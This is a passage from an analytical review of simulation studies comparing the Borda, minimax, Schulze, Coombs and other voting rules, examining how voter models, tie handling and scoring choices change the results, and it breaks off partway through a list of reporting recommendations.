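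Minimax and Borda can disagree even when there is a Condorcet winner. In Darlington's trials with ten candidates and 75 voters, a paradox occurred in about one election in 38. In the similar trials described in the previous section, Borda passed over a Condorcet winner in about one election in seven. Most of the evidence about Borda therefore comes from elections without a paradox, and simulations don't need to make paradoxes more common to obtain it. Leaving candidate quality out of the model removes the circumstances in which Borda does well.

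Darlington, who does not claim to be neutral on this point, rejected every rule that is not Condorcet-consistent before choosing the voter model, on grounds such as vote-splitting and strategic voting. His simulations are therefore a fair way to choose among the remaining rules, but weak evidence for rejecting Borda. Yet he writes in the later paper that a whole series of simulations in 2016 confirmed his suspicion that rules such as Borda and Kemeny do poorly in spatial elections. For Borda, the only 2016 evidence is the unreported run in which he removed quality from Study 11.

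The frequency of paradoxes also doesn't show that quality is absent from real elections. Darlington notes that his rate of one in 38 resembles the rate in real data. But quality makes paradoxes rarer and random errors make them more common, so a model with both quality and larger errors could produce the same rate as a model with neither. When Darlington replaced voters' opinions with random numbers, 26% of elections with five candidates and 75 voters had a paradox, as did 81% of those with forty candidates.

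### Party loyalty and misjudged positions

Party loyalty is the most familiar influence on voters besides policy and quality. Adams, Merrill and Grofman combine it with policy positions in *A Unified Theory of Party Competition*, but they study how parties compete, not which voting rule elects the best candidate. Zhang and colleagues also included party loyalty in their Senate simulations, but they scored winners partly on centrism.

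Party loyalty should not help Borda the way quality does. All voters share the same quality scale, but Democrats give the loyalty bonus to Democrats and Republicans give it to Republicans. The bonus therefore works like an extra issue on which each voter and candidate takes one of two positions, so a candidate's results against other candidates again depend on who is running.

*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* shows that Borda can overtake minimax even when candidates don't differ in quality. Its simulated electorates, modelled on each state and the District of Columbia, have 100,001 voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5. In the least idealized version, voters misjudge each candidate's position by up to 0.14, abstain unless a candidate is within 0.14 of them, and, in four-candidate elections, rank only candidates within 0.26. Under Borda, candidates get no points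 from ballots that don't rank them.

In four-candidate elections with two-peaked electorates, Borda had the winners closest to the median voter in 21 states, instant runoff in one and minimax in none. The Bucklin rule, which counts second and then lower places until some candidate has a majority, had the closest winners in 29. By the median voter theorem, Borda's winners could not have been closer than minimax's if everyone had voted, known every candidate's position and ranked every candidate.

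Misjudged positions alone cannot explain the change. They altered about 55% of the ballots in four-candidate elections but barely affected the comparison between minimax and instant runoff, as expected when independent errors average out over 100,001 voters. Short ballots, which reduced support for compromise candidates, affected that comparison most.

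## Studies that run the same rules under several voter models

Darlington reversed the order of Borda and minimax by adding one term to a single voter model. Other researchers, beginning in the 1970s, have run the same rules under entirely different models. Few of them tested minimax, but most tested another Condorcet-consistent rule, such as Black or Copeland, which elects the same candidate as minimax whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Large electorates in spatial models nearly always have a Condorcet winner, so these rules approximate minimax well there. They approximate it less well under impartial culture, where Merrill found a Condorcet winner in 76% of elections with five candidates and 53% with ten.

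### Random rankings and positions on issues

In 1978 Chamberlin and Cohen, in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, compared four rules under impartial culture and under a spatial model with four issues. Every election had four candidates and either 21 or 1,000 voters. In the spatial model the candidates were bunched near the centre, spread about as widely as the voters, or spread more widely still. The yardstick was Condorcet efficiency. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reprints the results, and these are the percentages for 1,000 voters:

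| Rule | Impartial culture | Spatial, candidates bunched | Spatial, spread like the voters | Spatial, widely spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 91 | 81 | 99 | 99 |
| Borda | 89 | 85 | 86 | 97 |
| Instant runoff | 92 | 32 | 60 | 84 |
| Plurality | 69 | 27 | 33 | 70 |

Borda came third of the four rules under impartial culture. In the spatial elections it came second, or first when the candidates were bunched. Its score stayed between 83% and 97% across all the settings with 21 and 1,000 voters. Borda ranked higher in the spatial elections mainly because instant runoff's score fell from 92% to as low as 32%.

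Minimax would score 100% in every column by definition, so the table is not useful for comparing it with Borda. Chamberlin and Cohen also recorded how central the winners were, which is a fairer test. With 1,000 voters and candidates bunched together, the Condorcet winner was the candidate nearest the centre of the electorate in 87% of elections, and the Borda winner was in 81%. Instant runoff elected the most central candidate in only 33% of elections, and plurality elected the least central one in 38%.

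These results depend on an unusual electorate. Hayes (1987) explains in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting* that each voter's position on the second issue was their position on the first plus random noise, the third was built from the second, and the fourth from the third. The correlation was therefore 0.83 between positions on the third and fourth issues but only 0.28 between positions on the first and fourth. Hayes considers this pattern arbitrary and doubts that the results generalise well.

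Bordley (1983), in *A Pragmatic Method for Evaluating Election Schemes through Simulation*, judged six election systems by total utility. According to Hayes, Borda came ahead of approval voting, and approval ahead of plurality, whatever the numbers of voters and candidates. The order was the same whether utilities came from a uniform or a normal distribution. Approval came close to Borda when there were many voters per candidate, and Bordley recommended it for mass elections. Changing how much voters agreed had a much larger effect. Bordley split the electorate into two equal groups and varied the correlation between their utilities. When the groups wanted exactly opposite things, letting one person decide could be better than any vote. When they wanted the same things, the choice of rule mattered little, except for approval.

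A follow-up, Bordley (1985), in *A precise method for evaluating election schemes*, refined the measures and ranked Borda first, followed by Copeland, approval and majority rule. Copeland is the stand-in for minimax here. (Bordley also tested a "Maximin Rule", but this is a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls and unrelated to head-to-head margins.)

Merrill's 1984 study measured Condorcet efficiency and social utility efficiency in the same elections. Under impartial culture with 25 voters, Borda's Condorcet efficiency fell from 91% with three candidates to 84% with ten, while its social utility efficiency stayed between 94% and 96%. In spatial elections with five candidates and uncorrelated issues, Borda elected 86% to 92% of Condorcet winners. When there were two issues in these elections, halving the candidates' spread lowered Borda's Condorcet efficiency by three percentage points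 and instant runoff's by 45.

The tables from Merrill's 1988 book that Accurate Democracy reprints include Black's rule, which allows a comparison with minimax because both rules elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. The tables cover impartial culture and eight spatial settings, with two or four issues, correlated or uncorrelated, and two spreads of candidates. Under impartial culture, Borda's social utility efficiency was 95% and Black's was 93%. In the spatial settings, Borda was one point ahead of Black in three and tied in five, even though more than 97% of those elections had a Condorcet winner.

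This is hard to reconcile with Darlington's trials, in which the Condorcet winner was usually closer to the voters whenever Borda elected someone else. Part of the explanation is that Merrill reported average utility in whole percentages. A Borda winner who is not the best candidate is usually nearly as good, so even frequent errors can lower the average by less than one point. The number of candidates also differed, with five in Merrill's elections and ten in Darlington's.

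Correlated issues help Borda too, and two of its three one-point leads came in those settings. When issues are correlated, voters are more spread out in some directions than in others. A candidate who is off-centre in a direction where voters agree is farther from them on average than one who is equally off-centre in a direction where they differ. The two tie head to head, but the first loses by more to central rivals, which lowers that candidate's Borda score.

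Merrill's percentages are also not comparable with those from other studies. Hayes points out that with two candidates, Merrill gives every rule 100% whereas Weber's formula gives 82%, so the two must have calculated efficiency differently. This does not affect the gap between Borda and Black within Merrill's tables.

In *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency based on simulation*, Merrill (1985) covered six rules and fitted a formula that predicts Condorcet efficiency from the number of candidates, the number of issues, the correlations between issues and the spread of the candidates.

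### Fifty-four rules and six sources of voters

Green-Armytage and colleagues ran the widest comparison of this kind. They tested 54 rules, including Borda and minimax, on elections with three candidates. A rule's efficiency score was the share of elections in which it chose the candidate with the highest total utility.

Green-Armytage and colleagues used six sources of voters, two of which were surveys. The first was the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey that asks German voters to rate politicians. They took 610 of these surveys, from 1977 to 2008, and made an election out of every set of three politicians in each one. They did the same with the American National Election Studies for ten presidential election years, and treated the ratings as utilities. The other four sources were artificial, with 99 voters in each election: impartial culture, impartial anonymous culture, and spatial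 models with one issue and with eight. In the spatial models, voters and candidates came from the same normal distribution, and utility fell linearly with distance. In impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture, each voter's utilities were three draws from a normal distribution.

They tested eleven points rules, which award fixed points for each place on a ballot, from plurality through Borda to a rule that counts only last places. They printed exact scores for the German surveys and plotted the other scores as curves. The table shows which ranked-ballot rule scored highest under each source.

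| Source of voters | Elections | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| German surveys | 126,637 | Borda, with 95.42% (minimax 95.19%) |
| American surveys | 847 | Tie between a points rule, an elimination rule and a Condorcet-consistent rule |
| Spatial model, eight issues | 30,000 | A points rule |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 30,000 | A points rule |
| Impartial culture | 30,000 | A points rule |
| Spatial model, one issue | 30,000 | The Condorcet-consistent rules, all level |

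Borda beat minimax by 0.23 percentage points in the German surveys, or about 290 elections. It was about 230 elections ahead of Black's rule, which scored 95.24% and differs from Borda only when there is a Condorcet winner. Black's rule was about 60 ahead of minimax, and those two differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. Most of Borda's advantage therefore came from electing a candidate whom the respondents rated more highly in total than the Condorcet winner.

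Green-Armytage and colleagues included a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the candidate with the highest total rating. Condorcet consistency restricts the choice only when there is a Condorcet winner, so no Condorcet-consistent rule could score higher than this one. It scored 95.35%, slightly below Borda.

A lead this small could easily depend on which politicians were in the surveys, because the 126,637 elections are far from independent. A typical survey covered eleven politicians, which gave 165 elections with each politician in 45 of them, and the same politicians appeared month after month. In the American surveys, one election changes a score by 0.12 points, so a lead as large as the German one would be a difference of two elections.

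In theory, Borda has the advantage in the random models, because normal utilities are symmetric, like uniform ones. In a very large electorate under impartial culture, Borda elects the candidate with the highest total utility about 74% of the time, and minimax about 72%. Both rates are far below the 95% in the German surveys because candidates are almost tied under impartial culture.

### Does the stability contradict a reversal?

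Green-Armytage and colleagues call their results highly robust across the six sources, which is true of the 54 rules as a group. The efficiency scores from the German surveys correlate at 0.987 with those from the eight-issue model and at 0.946 with those from the American surveys.

However, these correlations are not very informative about Borda and minimax, because they would barely change if the two rules swapped places under every source. In the German surveys, 45 of the 54 rules scored between 94.1% and 95.5%. The correlations depend mostly on the few rules outside that range, such as electing the favourite of one randomly chosen voter (52%) or adding up the ratings themselves (100%).

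The order of the rules changes in the one-issue model, where every points rule scored below every Condorcet-consistent rule. Green-Armytage and colleagues got the same result when they measured the winner's average utility instead. With random utilities, Borda was ahead. Scores from the one-issue model and impartial culture have a correlation of only 0.471, the lowest of any pair of models.

The eight-issue result is compatible with Darlington's finding that Borda lost to minimax in a spatial model without candidate quality, because he used only two issues. Borda's systematic error shrinks as the number of issues grows. With eight issues it is nearly gone, while 99 voters still leave plenty of sampling error for Borda to average out. The order of the two rules should therefore switch somewhere between one issue and eight, but Green-Armytage and colleagues tested no number in between. They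 chose one issue as an extreme case and eight as an example of higher-dimensional models in general.

Their surveys only weakly test Darlington's claim about quality. People who rate a politician presumably consider competence and honesty as well as policy, and Borda came out narrowly ahead, as his model that includes quality predicts. But the ratings do not separate quality from other influences, so Borda's lead could equally come from the number of issues people care about, from errors or from party loyalty.

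Three candidates are also the fewest that can separate Borda from minimax, and the differences are likely to be larger with more candidates. Laslier's *In Silico Voting Experiments* (2010) shows this effect in simulated elections that place 11 voters and the candidates at random on one issue, with every position equally likely. Borda elected the Condorcet winner in 87% of elections with three candidates, 78% with five and 62% with fifteen.

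The stability that Green-Armytage and colleagues report is therefore good evidence that the choice between Borda and minimax seldom matters much with three candidates and honest voters. Which of the two rules does better can still change with the voter model, as their own one-issue results show.

### Four kinds of society

Laslier wanted to show that different voter models suit different kinds of decision. He simulated four kinds of society and chose a separate criterion for most of them. He tested Borda, Copeland, plurality and approval voting, but not minimax.

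In the society he names after Jean-Jacques Rousseau, voters share a goal and differ only because they make mistakes. As in Truchon's model, they are better at comparing candidates who are further apart in the true order. With Laslier's main settings, the chance of a correct comparison is 60% for neighbours, 71% for candidates two places apart and 80% for three. He measured the winner's average position in the true order, where 1 is perfect:

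| Voters and candidates | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 5 voters, 5 candidates | 1.27 | 2.05 |
| 11 voters, 5 candidates | 1.12 | 1.73 |
| 11 voters, 15 candidates | 1.10 | 2.35 |

Laslier explains that the best candidate's hardest contest is against the second best, where voters are most often wrong. Copeland treats that contest like any other win or loss, whereas Borda also uses the size of the best candidate's wins over everyone else. With five voters and five candidates, 74.5% of elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 51.8% had one who was also the best candidate. In the 22.7% where the Condorcet winner was not the best candidate, minimax would have elected the wrong candidate, as Copeland did. In elections without a Condorcet winner, Copeland tends to understate how well minimax would do, because it ignores the size of losses and often produces ties.

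In a second society, each candidate proposes a different division of a fixed sum, and voters care only about their own share. Total utility is the same under every proposal, so Laslier measured inequality instead, using the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. In a version with 11 voters and widely varying proposals, a candidate picked at random had an average index of 0.42. The winners under Borda and Copeland both averaged 0.36 with three candidates, 0.32 with five and 0.26 with fifteen.

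The two rules had the same score to two decimal places even with fifteen candidates, when only 3% of elections had a Condorcet winner. A very unequal proposal leaves most voters with little, so most of them rank it low, which hurts it under either rule. Plurality did worse than a random choice, scoring 0.54 in the largest field, because a candidate can win first places by giving a few voters a great deal.

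In the other two societies, the measure of success favors one rule by definition. Under impartial culture, Laslier counted how often each rule elected the Borda winner, which Borda always does. Copeland did so in 89% of elections with three candidates and 70% with fifteen. In the spatial societies, he counted how often each rule elected the Condorcet winner or, with two issues, the Copeland winner, and Copeland elects both by definition. Borda's losses to Copeland there are therefore uninformative, though the fall in its score as candidates are added is still informative.

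### Two ways to put voters on one issue

Vandercruyssen (1999), in *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections*, tested minimax (under the name Simpson's rule), Borda and fourteen other rules. One set of simulations used random rankings. Another used single-peaked rankings, in which the candidates stand in a fixed order from left to right and each voter ranks them lower the further they are to either side of the voter's favourite. Each setting had 10,000 elections, with 25 or 26 voters. Vandercruyssen measured how often each rule elected the Condorcet winner and how often it elected the Borda winner.

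With random rankings, Borda elected the Condorcet winner about 85% of the time. In 10,000 single-peaked elections with 25 voters, it did so 9,642 times outright and 163 times in a tie, and failed to in the other 195. In Laslier's one-issue elections with five candidates, Borda elected the Condorcet winner only 78% of the time.

The two models describe the same kind of politics but generate elections differently. Laslier drew the candidates' positions at random, so the field was often lopsided, which misleads Borda. Vandercruyssen drew the rankings instead. With five candidates there are sixteen single-peaked rankings. If all are equally likely, six of them put the middle candidate first, four put each of its neighbours first and one puts each end candidate first. The electorate is then balanced around the middle candidate in every election, and both rules tend to elect that candidate. Some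 of the difference in results may also come from the number of voters, since Laslier used only 11.

Each of Vandercruyssen's two measures gives a perfect score to one of the rules. He considers Black's rule superior because it does well on both measures, but that is almost guaranteed because Black's rule combines the two rules that get perfect scores.

### Recent comparisons

Some recent studies vary the voter model but don't measure the quality of the winner. *Finding the Fairest Voting System Using Likelihood Analysis* (Pandit and Cutrone, 2023) counted how often ten rules, including Borda and minimax, broke the criteria in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no voting rule can satisfy them all. It used two voter models, impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture, with three to six candidates and up to 50,000 voters, and generated 10,000 sets of ballots for each setting.

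Borda and minimax differ most on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how voters rank those two. With three candidates and 1,000 voters, both broke it every time under impartial culture. Under impartial anonymous culture, minimax still broke it every time, and Borda 84% of the time. Minimax, unlike Borda, can also fail to place a candidate ahead of another whom every voter ranks lower. With four candidates and three voters, this happened in 13% of elections under impartial anonymous culture, but it never happened with 30 voters or more.

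This count favours Borda, which is surprising because Condorcet criticised the rule for letting a third candidate, Jack, affect the choice between Peter and Paul. But Pandit and Cutrone test the full ranking that each rule produces, so a breach that only swaps two losers counts as much as one that changes the winner. Minimax ranks the losers by their worst defeat, and its supporters seldom defend that ranking. The count also barely distinguishes between rules when there are more candidates. With four candidates and 100 voters or more, every rule that can break the criterion did so at least 99.7% of the time.

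Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, used nine voter models, more than any other study here. The models were impartial culture, spatial models with one, two and five issues, three versions of the Mallows model, and two models based on real rankings of sushi and of figure skaters. They compared fifteen points rules, including Borda but not minimax, mostly on panels of ten voters. They measured the winner's Borda score, the place that the least satisfied voter gave the winner, and a compromise between the two. When voters are honest, Borda always elects a candidate with the highest Borda score, so its first place on that measure doesn't depend on the voter model.

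*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* used spatial models, random models and real ballots, but it is only about instant runoff. In most of the models, instant runoff elected the weakest candidate at most 5% of the time under each of four definitions of "weakest", one of which is having the lowest Borda score.

The table lists the studies' comparisons of Borda with minimax or a substitute for it. A cell is empty if the study did not test that rule. "By definition" means that the measure used guarantees the result.

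| Study | Voter model | Yardstick | Better of Borda and minimax | Better of Borda and a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlin and Cohen | Spatial, four issues, candidates bunched | Winner nearest the centre | | Condorcet winner |
| Bordley | Several | Utility | | Borda (against Copeland) |
| Merrill | Impartial culture | Average utility | | Borda (against Black) |
| Merrill | Spatial, two or four issues | Average utility | | Level, or Borda by a point (against Black) |
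| Vandercruyssen | Random and single-peaked rankings | Elects the Condorcet winner | Minimax, by definition | Black, by definition |
| Vandercruyssen | Random and single-peaked rankings | Elects the Borda winner | Borda, by definition | Borda, by definition |
| Green-Armytage and colleagues | German surveys | Elects the highest total utility | Borda, by 0.23 points | Borda (against Black) |
| Green-Armytage and colleagues | American surveys | Elects the highest total utility | Too close to separate | Too close to separate |
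| Green-Armytage and colleagues | Impartial and impartial anonymous culture | Elects the highest total utility | Borda | Borda (against Black) |
| Green-Armytage and colleagues | Spatial, eight issues | Elects the highest total utility | Probably Borda, narrowly | Probably Borda, narrowly |
| Green-Armytage and colleagues | Spatial, one issue | Elects the highest total utility | Minimax | Black |
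| Laslier | Shared goal, voters make mistakes | Winner's place in the true order | | Borda (against Copeland) |
| Laslier | Division of a fixed sum | Equality of the winning proposal | | Level (against Copeland) |
| Laslier | Impartial culture | Elects the Borda winner | | Borda, by definition |
| Laslier | Spatial, one issue | Elects the Condorcet winner | | Copeland, by definition |
| Pandit and Cutrone | Impartial culture, 1,000 voters | Breaches of independence | Level | Level (against Copeland) |
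| Pandit and Cutrone | Impartial anonymous culture, 1,000 voters | Breaches of independence | Borda | Borda (against Copeland) |
| Ianovski and colleagues | Nine models | Welfare measured from ranks | | |
| *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* | Random, spatial and real ballots | Instant runoff elects the weakest candidate | | |

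## How trial selection and scoring change the size and order of the results

Merrill, Laslier and Darlington used different voter models and different methods, so either could explain conflicts between their results. Darlington's simulations help to separate the two because he kept the same two-issue spatial model for years, usually with ten candidates, while changing how he chose and scored the trials. Even with the same voter model, minimax beat Schulze in 82% of the trials that counted in one study and 51% in another. In a single table, Borda does better than Coombs by one measure and worse by another.

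### Ten studies, five definitions of the best candidate

Darlington writes that he had no favourite when he began his 2016 studies, and that he redesigned them around minimax after it kept winning. The ten studies without candidate quality use five definitions of the best candidate:

| Studies | The best candidate |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | The Condorcet winner before random errors in the voters' ratings produced a paradox |
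| 3, 7 | The Condorcet winner among 200 voters, when a random sample of 75 of them produces a paradox |
| 4, 5, 8 | The candidate closest to the centre of the voters |
| 9 | The Condorcet winner before a change from a symmetric to a lopsided distribution of positions produced a paradox |
| 10 | The Condorcet winner before one voter moved that candidate from first place to last and so produced a paradox |

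Study 5 used every election. The other nine kept only elections with a Condorcet paradox and discarded the rest.

Study 1 varied the number of candidates from five to twenty and the number of voters from 75 to 275, and minimax won all 108 comparisons. Studies 2 to 8 each used 75 voters and 100,000 trials. They had ten candidates, except in the comparisons with Kemeny, which had four because Kemeny takes too long to compute with more. Darlington counted a trial as a success for a rule if the rule elected the best candidate, and as a failure if it elected someone else or produced a tie. The table gives minimax's share of the decisive trials, in which one rule succeeded and the other failed.

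| Rival | Random errors | Sampling | Closest to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze | 76% | 82% | 82% |
| Coombs | 56% | 61% | 76% (all elections) |
| Instant runoff | 66% | 75% | 94% (all elections) |
| Plurality | 76% | 76% | 96% (all elections) |
| Approval | 82% | 89% | 98% (all elections) |
| Copeland | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Kemeny | 78% | 97% | 98% |

Studies 9 and 10 compared minimax only with Schulze, which had been its strongest rival on average. Minimax won 78% of the 1,057 decisive trials in Study 9 and 84% of the 13,615 in Study 10.

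Kemeny's low score in Study 8 is hard to explain. If three of the four candidates form a cycle and all of them beat the fourth, Kemeny elects whichever of the three has the smallest loss, who is nearly always also the minimax winner. Yet in 21,393 of the 100,000 trials, minimax elected the most central candidate and Kemeny elected a different one. Cycles of all four candidates would have to be common to produce so many disagreements. Darlington says only that Kemeny did poorly, and the result needs an independent check.

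### Counting a tie as a failure

Minimax's lead over Schulze comes almost entirely from ties. Darlington published the raw counts, so the comparison can be scored again without them:

| | Random errors | Sampling | Closest to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax right, Schulze wrong | 1,756 | 1,085 | 1,221 |
| Minimax right, Schulze tied | 3,457 | 3,579 | 4,148 |
| Schulze right, minimax wrong | 1,620 | 1,057 | 1,160 |
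| Minimax's share, ties counted as failures | 76% | 82% | 82% |
| Minimax's share, Schulze's ties left out | 52% | 51% | 51% |

The comparison between minimax and Copeland changes even more when Copeland's ties are excluded. Copeland tied in 96% of the paradoxes in Study 4. In the trials where it elected someone, minimax won 405 of the decisive ones and Copeland won 360, so minimax's share of decisive trials falls from 99% to 53%.

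Minimax rarely tied in these studies because Darlington had given it a tie-breaker, which compares the tied candidates on their second-worst margins, then their third-worst, and so on. Without the tie-breaker, minimax tied in 386 of 1,000 paradoxes with four candidates and 75 voters. With it, minimax tied in only 679 of 100,000. Schulze had no tie-breaker, so the scoring penalised it for ties, which Darlington had nearly eliminated for minimax.

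A good tie-breaker still helps in a small electorate. When Darlington compared his tie-breaker with an arbitrary choice among the tied candidates, the two methods gave different winners in 5,486 trials, and his gave the more central candidate in 63% of them. But ties become rare as the number of voters grows, so a score that depends on them is weak evidence about large elections.

Darlington accepted this point in four later studies and dropped every trial in which any of the rules tied. The best candidate was now defined as the one with the smallest mean distance from the voters. With 100 voters, minimax and Schulze disagreed in 3,965 of 100,000 paradoxes, and minimax elected the better candidate in 51.0% of these disagreements. With 1,000 voters, they disagreed in only 46 of 10,000 paradoxes, and minimax elected the better candidate in 25 of them. Chance could easily produce either lead.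 Darlington now calls the two rules essentially tied in the quality of their winners and prefers minimax because it is simpler.

Dropping ties also affects the results, because it removes close elections, which are the hardest to get right. A tie under plurality removed the whole trial, even from the comparison between minimax and Schulze. Breaking Schulze's ties at random would have been a compromise, but the 2016 counts can't be rescored that way because Darlington did not record whether the best candidate was among those tied.

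Darlington also tested whether a tie-breaker could put Schulze ahead. He generated three million elections with 75, 100 or 500 voters and ignored those in which Schulze tied. Minimax beat Schulze by 743 trials to 633. In a second count, limited to trials in which minimax had needed its tie-breaker, minimax won by 700 to 566. If both counts come from the same three million elections, as his description suggests, Schulze won by 67 to 43 in the 110 disagreements where minimax needed no tie-breaker. Minimax's small lead would then come from its tie-breaker, not from electing the candidate with the smallest worst loss.

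### Borda, Coombs and the two ways to keep score

In later trials with 100 and 1,000 voters, Darlington compared the Condorcet winner with the winners under nine rules, including Borda. For trials in which the two winners differed, he reported the share in which the Condorcet winner was the better candidate. He also reported its net lead, the number of trials in which it was better minus the number in which the other rule's winner was. The table shows three of the nine rules. Majority judgment elects the candidate with the highest median rating.

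| Rule | Disagreements | Condorcet winner better | Net lead of Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, 100 voters | 14,722 | 69.9% | 5,846 |
| Coombs, 100 voters | 8,203 | 80.0% | 4,925 |
| Majority judgment, 100 voters | 26,684 | 84.0% | 18,126 |
| Borda, 1,000 voters | 14,455 | 87.0% | 10,709 |
| Coombs, 1,000 voters | 8,510 | 91.9% | 7,132 |
| Majority judgment, 1,000 voters | 10,795 | 83.1% | 7,153 |

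With 100 voters, Borda looks better than Coombs by share, because it is right in 30.1% of its disagreements with the Condorcet winner and Coombs in only 20.0%. By net lead, Coombs looks better, because it has 921 fewer trials to make up. The two measures are related:

net lead = disagreements × (2 × share − 1).

Coombs is usually wrong when it departs from the Condorcet winner, but it departs little more than half as often as Borda. A rule that departed from the Condorcet winner once in 100,000 elections, and chose badly that time, would have the worst possible share and almost the best possible net lead.

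When two rules have picked different winners in an election, the share indicates which of the two is probably better. Net lead is more useful for choosing a rule in advance, because it also accounts for how often the choice matters. Darlington's direct comparison of Coombs and Borda is consistent with net lead. In 100,000 elections with 100 voters, including paradoxes, Coombs did better in 10,813 and Borda in 9,737.

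When the electorate grew from 100 to 1,000 voters, majority judgment disagreed with the Condorcet winner far less often, and its net deficit fell by three-fifths. Darlington overlooks this large change because he ranks the rules by share. He notes that majority judgment was the only rule to gain on the Condorcet winner, but calls the gain of 0.9 percentage points trivial. With 1,000 voters, majority judgment ranks first of the nine rules by share and Coombs ranks fourth. By net lead, majority judgment and Coombs are almost tied for first, and Borda is third.

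### What a paradox-only result is worth

Minimax and Schulze can elect different winners only when there is a Condorcet paradox, which is rare. Darlington found paradoxes in one of every 38 elections with ten candidates and 75 voters. With 10,000 voters, they almost disappeared.

Results from paradoxes alone therefore need to be multiplied by the paradox rate. In Study 4, minimax elected the most central candidate 4,209 more times than Schulze in 100,000 paradoxes. At one paradox in 38 elections, that is about 111 more successes in 100,000 elections. Leaving out Schulze's ties reduces the lead to 61 in 100,000 paradoxes, or about two in 100,000 elections. Darlington selected trials even more narrowly in Study 9, where only about one in 250 elections qualified, so minimax's 589 extra successes in 100,000 trials also amount to about two in 100,000 elections.

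A difference measured only in trials without a Condorcet winner has to be multiplied by the share of elections that lack one, and that share depends on who is voting. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić 2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-ballot elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 in Scotland, but in only about 74% of 22,309 internet polls. Minimax and Schulze both elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so a difference between them would matter about seventy times as often in the polls as in the American elections.

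For rules that are not Condorcet-consistent, keeping only trials with a Condorcet paradox can also change the order of the results. These are Darlington's later figures for 100 voters, with minimax as the opponent. He lists Borda's results in paradoxes under the name "Black's rule".

| | Disagreements with minimax | Minimax better | Net lead of minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, 100,000 elections with a Condorcet winner | 14,722 | 69.9% | 5,846 |
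| Borda, 100,000 paradoxes | 51,899 | 53.8% | 3,903 |
| Coombs, 100,000 elections with a Condorcet winner | 8,203 | 80.0% | 4,925 |
| Coombs, 100,000 paradoxes | 53,827 | 60.2% | 11,029 |

In paradoxes, Borda is ahead of Coombs on both measures. But if one election in 38 is a paradox, Coombs is again ahead of Borda over all elections, because minimax's net lead per 100,000 elections is about 5,100 over Coombs and 5,800 over Borda. Paradoxes contribute about 100 of the 5,800.

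The choice of trials can also determine the result before any voting rule is applied. In Study 10, Darlington took an election with a Condorcet winner and moved that candidate from first place to last on one ballot. This reduces each of the candidate's margins by two. With 75 voters every margin is odd, so a candidate who had won every contest by at least one vote now loses none by more than one. Darlington kept the trial only if it had become a paradox, in which every candidate loses at least once. Every candidate's worst loss is then at least one vote, so none can be smaller than the original Condorcet winner's.

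Minimax therefore always elects that candidate or ties them for first. It elected them in 80,520 of the 100,000 trials, and its 19,480 failures must all have been ties that the tie-breaker decided wrongly or left unbroken. Schulze elected them in 71,255. Because of the same one-vote losses, the original winner is almost always at least tied for first under Schulze too, so most of Schulze's failures should also have been ties. The study shows how well Darlington's tie-breaker works, but it could not have shown that minimax's criterion favors the wrong candidate.

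A later study has a milder form of the same problem. Darlington started with elections that had no Condorcet winner and moved every voter slightly at random, up to five times, until one appeared. He abandoned about two-thirds of the trials because none had appeared after five moves. In the remaining trials, minimax had picked the eventual Condorcet winner 73% of the time, Schulze 68% and Black 48%. These were the trials in which small changes of opinion were enough to produce a Condorcet winner, which suits minimax because it elects the candidate closest to being one. Minimax also won when Darlington repeated the study without a limit on the number of moves.

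### More candidates, "better" or "best", and average loss

Darlington lists five features that made his later studies more sensitive to differences between rules. He used ten candidates, gave a win to the rule that elected the better of two winners instead of only to a rule that elected the best candidate, reported results as shares of disagreements, separated elections with and without a paradox, and ran 100,000 trials in most studies. He suggests that these choices may explain why he found larger differences than many other researchers. Green-Armytage and colleagues used three candidates and counted a rule as successful only if it elected the best one. They found that most rules elect the candidate with the highest total utility about equally often.

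Unlike the other four, the number of trials does not change the size of a difference. More trials only make a small difference easier to distinguish from chance.

Adding candidates gives two rules more chances to disagree. With 75 voters, a paradox occurred once in 183 elections when Darlington used four candidates and once in 38 when he used ten. But a larger field also makes the typical mistake cheaper, because the runner-up is closer to the best candidate. For a very large electorate drawn from his distribution, the average distance between the voters and a candidate can be calculated exactly:

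| Candidates | Most central | Runner-up | Random candidate | Share of the possible gain if the runner-up wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.71 | 1.77 | 19% |
| 10 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.77 | 86% |

The last column gives the social utility efficiency of a rule that always elects the runner-up, assuming utility falls in proportion to distance. Counting trials gives a wrong choice between two candidates the same weight in a field of three as in a field of ten, although on average the mistake adds about four times as much distance in the field of three.

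The number of decisive trials depends on whether a rule must elect the best candidate or only a better one than the other rule elects. In Study 5, which counted only the most central candidate as a success, minimax beat Coombs in 6,745 trials and lost in 2,160. Neither rule elected the most central candidate in another 12,197 trials, so any difference between their winners in those trials didn't count. When Darlington later compared the two rules on which winner was more central, with 100 voters instead of 75, minimax won 8,059 trials and lost 2,558. Minimax won 76% of the decisive trials in both cases, but its net lead rose from 4,585 trials to 5,501. Scoring by the better winner should usually increase the number of decisive trials, especially with many candidates, because two rules can then easily disagree without either electing the best one.

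Scoring by average utility shrinks the gaps further. With 1,000 voters, Borda elected a worse candidate than the Condorcet winner in 12,582 of 100,000 elections. If each mistake had lost as much utility as electing a typical runner-up instead of the best of ten candidates, Borda's social utility efficiency would have fallen by less than two percentage points. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Borda is most likely to pass over the most central candidate when another is nearly as central. The same result can therefore be reported as Borda electing the worse candidate in 87% of disagreements, a net loss in 10.7% of elections, or a loss of less than two points of efficiency.

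None of these figures is wrong, but a reader needs several of them to judge how much a difference between two rules matters. A comparison should report at least:

- how many elections the program generated, how many the researcher kept, and the condition for keeping them;
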